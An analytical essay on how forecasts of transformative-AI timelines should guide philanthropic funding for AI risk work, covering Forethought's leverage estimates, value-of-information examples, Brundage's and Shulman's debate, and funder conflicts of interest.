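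The resources available for reducing AI risk also grow over time. Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a footnoted version of the note, bases its estimate of this growth on the effective altruism movement. The number of people in the movement grew by 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020, and committed money grew by about 24% a year, excluding FTX's. If growth of 10% to 25% a year continued, the movement would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. It would also understand the problem better. Researchers have only recently analysed some threats in depth, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup, and they may find better ways to prevent them with another decade of work.

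### What is a percentage point of risk worth?

Taylor and MacAskill's most original point is that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what would happen otherwise. Write *S* for the chance of avoiding AI takeover and *F* for the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. A project that raises these by Δ*S* and Δ*F* adds

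Δ*S* × *F* + (*S* + Δ*S*) × Δ*F*

Forethought calls Δ*S* × *F* takeover impact and the rest trajectory impact. Trajectory impact comes from improving a future that humans still control, for instance by preventing coups or helping people reason well about public questions.

By their estimates, *F* is 30% to 50% higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Takeover work therefore breaks even when

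Δ*S* in 2027 = Δ*S* in 2035 × (*F* in 2035 ÷ *F* in 2027)

Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. On either estimate, someone who could reduce the risk by two points in 2027 but only one in 2035 would have more leverage in 2027.

This compares leverage alone. A funder who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one would need a reduction of 2.6 to 3 points in 2027 to break even, and one who thinks it half as likely would need only 0.65 to 0.75. Reasonable people disagree about the probabilities by more than a factor of two, so a funder's timelines can easily matter more than the difference in *F*.

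The difference in *F* is also too small to outweigh a strong neglectedness argument. If near-term work has three times the leverage, as *Timelines to what?* assumes, dividing by 1.5 still leaves it with twice as much. The dispute then depends mostly on whether the threefold figure is roughly right.

### How much of this is judgment?

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated *F* by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on avoiding AI takeover and the other failures above it in the table. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.

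| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Those values surviving reflection and bargaining | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
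| Published value of the future, *F* | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

In the first row, for the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. That adds about 19 percentage points of risk. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining the advantage and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does, which adds 5 points. By 2045, the American risk falls to about 2 points and the Chinese risk rises to 25. The total hardly changes, but the main danger shifts from an American coup to Chinese dominance.

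Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines. In the table, though, that factor makes the 2035 future only 5% to 8% better than the 2027 one. Most of the difference comes from the rows on values and reflection, and Taylor calls her numbers in those rows "illegible guesses". Concentration of power also affects the row on values, because rule by 100 people would still be dangerous, but readers cannot work out the size of that effect from the table.

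The 2045 figures also contain a discrepancy. Taylor's four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which lowers her estimate of the 2035 future's advantage over the 2045 one from 93% to about 75%.

The two disagree almost fivefold about the value of the future in 2027, but they roughly agree on the ratio between 2027 and 2035. That agreement is weak evidence, because they worked together and exchanged arguments. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future highest. The figure of 1.5 is therefore a useful reminder to consider *F*, but too fragile to base grant decisions on.

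### Why the answer differs for people and money

For work on preventing AI takeover, Forethought recommends that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on short timelines, and that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035. In a 2027 scenario, a shortage of skilled people limits what the field can do, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time available. With more time, funders can build organisations gradually and perhaps hire AI workers.

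Growth in the field affects researchers and funders differently. Suppose that the field has two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027, and that returns diminish with the exponent of 0.3 from Cook and Corlouer's model. An extra unit of resources would then achieve 29% to 59% as much in 2035 as in 2027. A researcher has about the same number of hours to offer in either year, so they achieve more by working in 2027. A funder whose savings grow as fast as the field has two to six times as much to give in 2035, and achieves 26% to 71% more in total by waiting until then.

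Neither result holds in every case. Many people in the field are early in their careers, as Delaney notes, and may be much more influential in ten years. The funder loses its advantage if other donors' wealth grows much faster than its own, as Carol N expects.

Coefficient Giving's lack of staff time is some evidence that people are scarcer than money. EA Funds made a similar judgment when it launched a fund for transformative AI. It bet that a lot of money is coming and that too few organisations exist to use it, though it was also seeking donations at the time.

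For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively favours long timelines, because improving the future only helps if humanity avoids takeover, which it considers more likely in the later scenarios. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 70% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2045 one, for example, the same improvement is worth 29% more in 2045. But if the achievable improvement is more than 22% smaller in 2045, trajectory work is worth more in the 2027 scenario. A drop that large is quite possible, since many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies and would have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. Taylor and MacAskill say they do not know whether the achievable improvement rises or falls with time, so their recommendation here is weaker than the one about takeover.

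The deadline in their 2027 scenario was almost two years away when they wrote about it in January 2026, and it is now little more than one year away. New grants have less time to help, so their leverage in that scenario has fallen, even though the AI Futures Project's November forecasts make the scenario look more likely. A funder who raises the estimate of its probability without lowering the estimate of leverage will give the scenario too much weight.

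### Four grants in three scenarios

Forethought gives four examples of work whose value depends on the timeline. The table applies them to its three scenarios.

| Grant | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach to students | Little value, since most are still studying | A 17-year-old reached in 2027 is 25 and may be doing research | The same person is 35 and may lead a team |
| Support for junior political candidates | Little value, since they have no time to reach an influential office | Some may have moved up to national office | Some may hold senior positions |
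| Building up AI safety research in China | Limited value, since an American company probably leads | More valuable, since China may lead | Most valuable, since China is as likely to lead as the United States |
| Detailed safety plans using present techniques | Most valuable, since companies can apply them directly | Less valuable if the techniques have changed | Probably out of date |

American law bars charities, including foundations, from supporting political candidates, so only people giving their own money can fund them.

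Slow projects can be worth funding even if AI might arrive before they pay off. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly how long it takes to plan, write and publish a book and for people to notice it. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline, and has to be only 1.25 times as good as a project that pays off immediately. Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 gave a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033, so a project that pays off at that date keeps only 37% of its value and has to be 2.7 times as good. Neither calculation includes the extra leverage that early work may have.

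Ord guesses that if the project someone would choose before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after accounting for them. The best option is often several times as good as the next one, so it can still be the best after a large discount. Ord recommends hedging against AI arriving early, but he argues in *Broad Timelines* that people already working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more.

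The discount also assumes that a late project is worthless. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that researchers can hand an unfinished research programme to later AI systems, so that those systems rely less on their own judgment about what to study. This argument is plausible for alignment theory, but it does not apply to a politician who is still in a state legislature when the important decisions are made.

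### One team for short timelines

Claire Zabel set up Coefficient Giving's Short Timelines Special Projects team in 2025. The team asks what the foundation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Coefficient Giving organises its other AI teams by theme, such as governance and technical safety, and expects them to hedge across different timelines. It still funds work that is slow to have an effect, such as scholarships and support for student groups, and its 2026 recruitment page, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, advertises for a specialist to support Chinese contributions to AI safety.

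Zabel's team devotes a smaller share of its work to grantmaking than the thematic teams do. It also researches which projects ought to exist, recruits founders, brings together people working on related problems, and sometimes works with for-profit companies. This is a sensible answer to Forethought's doubts about the value of money on short timelines, because it uses money to relieve the shortage of people and organisations. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that shorter timelines led another of the foundation's teams to spend more effort creating new organisations, since nobody had submitted good proposals to fill many important gaps.

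In its June 2026 job advertisement *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*, Coefficient Giving called transformative AI "plausible within one to four years". It argued that it did not need to be certain of short timelines to have a team working on them, because the downside of being prepared for early arrival is probably much smaller than the downside of being unprepared. This is a good argument for one team, which takes a small part of a budget of more than $1 billion, but a much weaker one for moving most of the budget, because the foundation would have to give up slow work that it could not restart in time.

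Even Coefficient Giving seems unsure how far its budget has already shifted towards short-timelines projects. In November 2025, its *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team* said a new chief of staff might write a memo on how much of the division's work was a bet on short timelines, and how to raise or lower that share. Without such an estimate, a funder cannot tell whether another short-timelines grant would correct an imbalance or make it worse.

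## Is more timelines research worth its cost?

A better forecast helps a funder only if it might lead to different grants. Economists measure this as the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something beforehand.

Suppose a foundation can put its whole budget into either a fast portfolio, which pays off within two years, or a slow one, which takes a decade. The table gives invented figures for the good each would do, in arbitrary units.

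| Portfolio | If AGI comes soon | If AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Slow | 2 | 8 |

If the foundation gives AGI a 40% chance of coming soon, the fast portfolio has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and the slow one 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, so it should choose the fast one. The two portfolios have equal expected value if the chance is one third, and the slow one is better if the chance is lower.

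A foundation that could find out for certain would always pick the right portfolio, and its expected value would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8, so perfect knowledge is worth 2.4. Real research only moves the estimate up or down. The two results in each row of the next table are equally likely.

| New estimate after the research | Best choice | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% or 35% | Fast either way | 6.4 | 0 |
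| 50% or 30% | Fast at 50%, slow at 30% | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| 60% or 20% | Fast at 60%, slow at 20% | 7.2 | 0.8 |

The research in the first row informs the foundation but doesn't benefit it, because the foundation would choose the fast portfolio whichever result it got. The starting estimate matters as much as the size of the change. A foundation that began at 70% would gain nothing from research that moved it to 80% or 60%, since both are far above one third.

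A gain of 0.2 is about 3% of 6.4. If impact rises in proportion to spending, a foundation with a budget of $1 billion a year should be willing to pay about $30 million for it. By this measure, Epoch AI's latest grant, at almost $23 million a year, would be worth its cost if Epoch's work could move the estimate by ten points and the foundation's decision was that finely balanced.

In practice, a foundation chooses among hundreds of grants, each with its own threshold. Almost any change in the estimate will reverse a few decisions, but a small change reverses only close ones, where choosing wrongly does little harm. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the gain grows with the square of the change, so moving the estimate by five points is worth a quarter as much as moving it by ten.

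### Large corrections and small ones

Cook and Corlouer's spending model gives a less artificial answer. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used it to examine what a funder gains by correcting its timeline. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039).

A funder who was certain of the medium timeline, then became certain of the short one, would raise *U* (roughly the probability that AGI goes well) from 0.178 to 0.213, or by 20%, by changing its spending schedule. A funder who switched from the short timeline to the medium one would raise it from 0.127 to 0.172, or by 35%. Cook's summary gives similar figures but swaps the two cases, apparently by mistake, since he also found that funders who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain the most. That makes sense, because a funder who has spent too early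 cannot get the money back.

Correcting the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even moving it from 40% to 60% brought very little. A funder who is undecided between the two timelines already follows a compromise schedule that does fairly well under either.

These results depend on Cook's guesses about dozens of inputs, but they fit the simpler example. Research is worth most when it can show that one of two very different views is wrong. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and FRI's experts are 22 years apart, so evidence that discredited either forecast would be extremely valuable to a funder who had trusted that forecast. Another model that moved the AI Futures Project's median by four months would be worth almost nothing.

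According to Cook, funders were spending too slowly even for the medium timeline, so they could have improved their spending schedules without more timelines research.

### Brundage's case against more research

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, had made a broader argument that July in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (Brundage, 2022). He accepted that timelines matter and that some people should study them. But he doubted that more work would help as much as many people assumed, though he did not know how much effort was already going into it.

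He thought the research had already persuaded most of the people it was going to. Early surveys and reports had helped show that AGI was reasonable to discuss. By 2022 there were credible surveys, government reports that took the idea seriously, and a book by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. Slightly better evidence of the same kind was unlikely to change the minds of people who still dismissed the idea, and governments can act without everyone agreeing.

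Brundage had also found that foresight was less useful than it sounds. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022, because they knew what companies were working on, but this did not help them much to prepare. They still had to study each system once it existed, coordinate with other organisations and alert people who had ignored the earlier forecasts.

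His fourth argument is the most relevant to funders. He agreed that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is 100 years away. But he thought that within a more reasonable range, most of the right actions were the same: assess the risks of AI systems rigorously, start serious regulation, bring capable people into companies and governments, and do basic safety research.

Brundage's argument is partly out of date. The evidence he thought sufficient in 2022 showed that AGI was plausible this century, but it can't settle whether AGI will come in the next two years, which funders now disagree about. His experience at OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because he had better information than most forecasters and still found little use for it. But he worked on a policy team whose job would have been much the same whether timelines were short or long. A foundation has more decisions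 that depend on timelines, such as how fast to spend its capital.

### Costs that scale with the probability

In the comments on *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that some projects could use up nearly all of the effective altruism movement's money. His examples included backing a preferred AI company, chip production and political spending. Whether to fund such projects depends on how likely AGI is within a given period. If AGI is twice as likely to come in the next ten years, it is worth spending twice as much on a result that helps only if AGI comes in that time.

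Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $600 million if AGI arrived within ten years, but nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance of AGI by then, its expected value is $60 million, so a funder should reject it. At 20%, the value is $120 million, so a funder should pay for it.

Shulman added that shorter AGI timelines reduce the value of slow projects outside AI. If the median date for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important as it would otherwise be. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that AGI has not arrived after 30 years is 35%.

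Brundage partly conceded the point, saying that if he were rewriting the essay, he would probably mention such projects as a prominent counterexample that justified some further timelines work. He still thought that backing an AI company might make sense even if AGI were far off, and that if it was a bad idea, the reason would probably be something else, such as faster competition.

He also accepted that timelines affect technical research. One commenter said that with five years left, he would scale up the best existing safety methods despite their flaws. With ten years he would look for new concepts, and with 20 he would spend more time training others. The commenter guessed that between a quarter and half of AI safety researchers would find better timelines similarly useful. He thought the ratio between two timelines mattered more than the number of years between them, so the difference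 between 5 and 10 years was important and the difference between 20 and 25 much less so. This agrees with Cook's finding that only large corrections are worthwhile.

### Plans that work on any timeline

In April 2025, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI, went further than Brundage. She argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close, so it was time to work on solutions. She wrote that a plan is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing if every new forecast changes it. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse.

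The invented example can test this argument if we add a third portfolio that yields 7 whether AGI comes soon or late. This portfolio beats both others at a 40% chance of AGI coming soon, and is at least as good as either at any chance between 17% and 50%. Research that moves the estimate to 50% or 30% is then worthless, and perfect knowledge is worth 1.8 instead of 2.4. But if the third portfolio yields only 6, the foundation would never choose it after that research, and the research is again worth 0.2.

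The argument therefore depends on how good the robust plan is. A pause would help on most timelines if campaigners could win one, but their chance of success also depends on timing. Commenters pointed out that timing determines which American administration will make the most important decisions, and so which party's politicians it is most useful to know. One asked whether warning signs would come early enough for the public to react. PauseAI's leader herself thought timelines were more useful for planning individual careers than for choosing between policies.

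### Brundage's change of mind

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 to work on AI policy independently (Fortune, 2024). In his farewell essay, *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he withdrew part of his earlier argument. He still thought that many policies didn't depend much on the exact timeline. But he had come to believe that most policymakers act only when a situation seems urgent, so if AI is urgent, somebody has to explain credibly why. His example was COVID-19, which arrived after many warnings about pandemics had failed to produce enough preparation.

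Two months later, Brundage made that case himself in *Time's Up for AI Policy*. He wrote that AI better than people in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years. He called for comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025, and told readers to look for ways to help within months instead of planning to have an impact several years later.

The United States had no comprehensive AI regulation by that deadline. One failure is weak evidence about whether urgency can persuade policymakers, and Brundage had warned that even very rigorous forecasting might be followed by slow action. The advice to readers is also risky, because someone who gave up a five-year project in December 2024 would otherwise be almost two-fifths of the way through it now, and might have finished it before AGI arrived.

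Brundage's change of mind gives a different reason to fund forecasts. In the value-of-information example, a funder buys research to improve its own grants. Brundage wants research that persuades governments, and he thought persuading them would require measuring what AI can do and extending the trend. For that purpose, whether people outside the field find a forecast credible matters more than whether it would change the funder's plans.

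### Has the research changed anyone's plans?

In 2022, Brundage said he would value timelines research more if he saw several historical cases in which it had led people to change their plans sensibly, in ways that earlier evidence could not have justified. He would also accept realistic examples of a moderate difference in timelines leading to substantially different policies.

Forethought comes close to providing the second. It favours work on preventing AI takeover for timelines of 2 to 10 years, and trajectory work for longer ones. But these priorities are for researchers and funders, whereas Brundage was thinking of government policy.

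The historical cases are less convincing. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI first, and this change of mind led to one of the largest programmes in the field. But his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive came mostly from private conversations with technical advisers. His case shows that a belief about timelines can redirect a foundation, but not that the foundation needed a research team to form that belief.

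Open Philanthropy's later reports broadly confirmed that estimate. Research that confirms a plan can still have been worth funding, just as a medical test can be worth having even when it comes back negative. Cotra claims that a much later date would have shifted the foundation's work, which suggests that the research had value before its result was known. Brundage's test leaves out this value because it counts only research that changed a plan.

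Coefficient Giving's recent growth only partly passes the test. The head of its AI grantmaking bases his shorter timeline largely on things he could have observed without a forecasting model, such as company revenue and his own use of AI. But he also mentions that many experts have moved their dates earlier, and that the people who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct. He could make that second point only because some of them had published forecasts to compare with events.

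There is clearer evidence that timelines have affected staffing. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Claire Zabel*, Zabel ran the foundation's field-building team until 2024 and now leads its short-timelines team. Moving an experienced manager from work that takes effect slowly to work that takes effect quickly is a real change of plan, but the foundation has not said how much timelines research, rather than new AI models, contributed to it.

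Critics and defenders of the earlier research disagree about whether it had any effect. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to refute his view that Open Philanthropy reached bad timelines through invalid reasoning, promoted them publicly, and let them control its funding. He thinks admitting ignorance would have been better than publishing wrong numbers. A commenter replied that the reports were meant to advance discussion, not to promote a belief, and that Open Philanthropy's timelines had made little difference to its grants for technical research.

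This is an awkward defence of the research against Yudkowsky's claim that it was influential and did harm. If grant-makers barely used it, as the commenter says, it did technical grants little good as well as little harm. The reports may still have been valuable in other areas, such as choosing causes or planning how fast to spend. A funder deciding whether to pay for more should record which grants each report changed. None of the large funders seems to have published such a record.

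### Who pays the forecasters?

A forecast is also less useful to a funder if it contains the same errors as the funder's own views. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the research that informs its decisions. Epoch AI's list of its larger donations gives amounts totalling roughly $50 million, of which about $48 million came from Coefficient Giving. A funder's influence over which organisations survive and which questions they study is a more realistic worry than direct pressure, and nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving tells Epoch what to conclude. An organisation that studies AI progress also has more to gain if AI progress seems important.

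Epoch also does paid work for the companies it measures. It developed a mathematics benchmark for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes, and it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This hedge is sensible, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it reports on.

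Funding has not produced uniform opinions. *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch, as an example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which is close to the forecasts of FRI's experts and far from those of the AI Futures Project.

Shared evidence is a bigger problem than shared funding. Most recent forecasts use METR's time horizons, Epoch's data or reports from a few AI companies, and forecasters read one another's work. One commenter on Brundage's essay complained that many people simply deferred to Cotra. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is *c*, then their average is only as informative as

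*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent forecasts. In November, the AI Futures Project used six methods to date a superhuman AI researcher. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, an invented figure, they are worth about 1.7 independent forecasts. A seventh method with the same correlation would add only 0.04, whereas a truly independent one would add 1. A funder should therefore pay far more for a new kind of evidence than for another model that uses the same data.

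AI companies control much of the new evidence. In December 2024, Brundage wrote that they had no secret insight and that the evidence was all public. That claim is harder to make after METR's study of Anthropic, which relied on internal data that the company then partly redacted. Brundage also warned that both commercial and academic incentives skew work on measuring AI progress, and he saw a large opportunity for non-profits. Non-profits can remove some of the commercial bias, but only if companies let them see the data and publish their findings.

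### Do the safeguards work?

Funders have tried to protect themselves with outside panels, prizes for dissent and published models. Panels bring in people with other views, as FRI's tournament did. But FRI receives most of its known grants from the same foundation, so its panels' funding is less independent than their opinions. Prizes attract arguments that a funder would not have thought to commission, though the funder or its chosen judges still decide which critics are right. Neither the Future Fund nor Open Philanthropy announced a change in its probabilities as a result of its prize contest.

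Publishing the data and calculations has the best record. It let Grace correct Armstrong and Sotala, and let outsiders catch FRI's misreported survey result. It also lets anyone see that Cook's summary doesn't match his detailed results. Critics didn't need to be better forecasters than the author to make any of these checks.

Publishing a model does little to correct errors that every model shares. If METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in real work, every model built on them will forecast dates that are too early, even if its code is public. Naam's use of company records is valuable because it can reveal a mistake that another analysis of the same benchmark would repeat.

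### What publishing a forecast does

Public forecasts may also change the date they are meant to predict. Brundage recalled that around 2017 many effective altruists were wary of discussing short timelines in public because they feared speeding up AI progress or competition between developers. The mood had changed by 2022, but a commenter on his essay still thought timelines research could motivate people to build AI they expected to see in their lifetimes.

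Timelines research could also increase investment in AI companies, because it may convince investors that AGI is near without convincing them that it is dangerous. A researcher who had published a paper on AI progress said in 2025 that he had worried about this beforehand, but had noticed no jump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. He added that venture capital firms seemed more interested in small companies that build products on existing models, since most firms could not afford to invest in the leading developers. Nvidia's share price is a poor test, though, because many other things affect it, and investors could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on the stock market.

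The leading AI companies probably learn the least from public forecasts, since they can see their own unreleased models. Forecasts may affect governments more. A forecast that AGI is near could lead a government to regulate it or to try to build it before a rival does, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

A funder could avoid this risk by keeping its forecasts private. Its own grants would still benefit, but it would lose the outside criticism that has caught several errors, and governments would have to rely more on what AI companies tell them. Keeping forecasts private makes most sense for detailed claims about how a company could speed up its research, and little sense for trends anyone can already see in public models.

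Governments and the public also use much of the data behind timelines forecasts without adopting anyone's date for AGI. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, about an update to the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a rise in the 50% time horizon from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. The rise shows that AI is taking on longer tasks. It also implies a doubling time of a little over four months, which is one of the main inputs to short forecasts.

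Epoch has advised the EU AI Office and the British government. One example it gives is estimating how many developers a rule would cover if the rule applied above a certain amount of training computation. A regulator needs that estimate whether AGI is two years away or twenty. Such measurements can be worth their cost if several governments and foundations use them, even when no single user would gain enough to pay for them alone.
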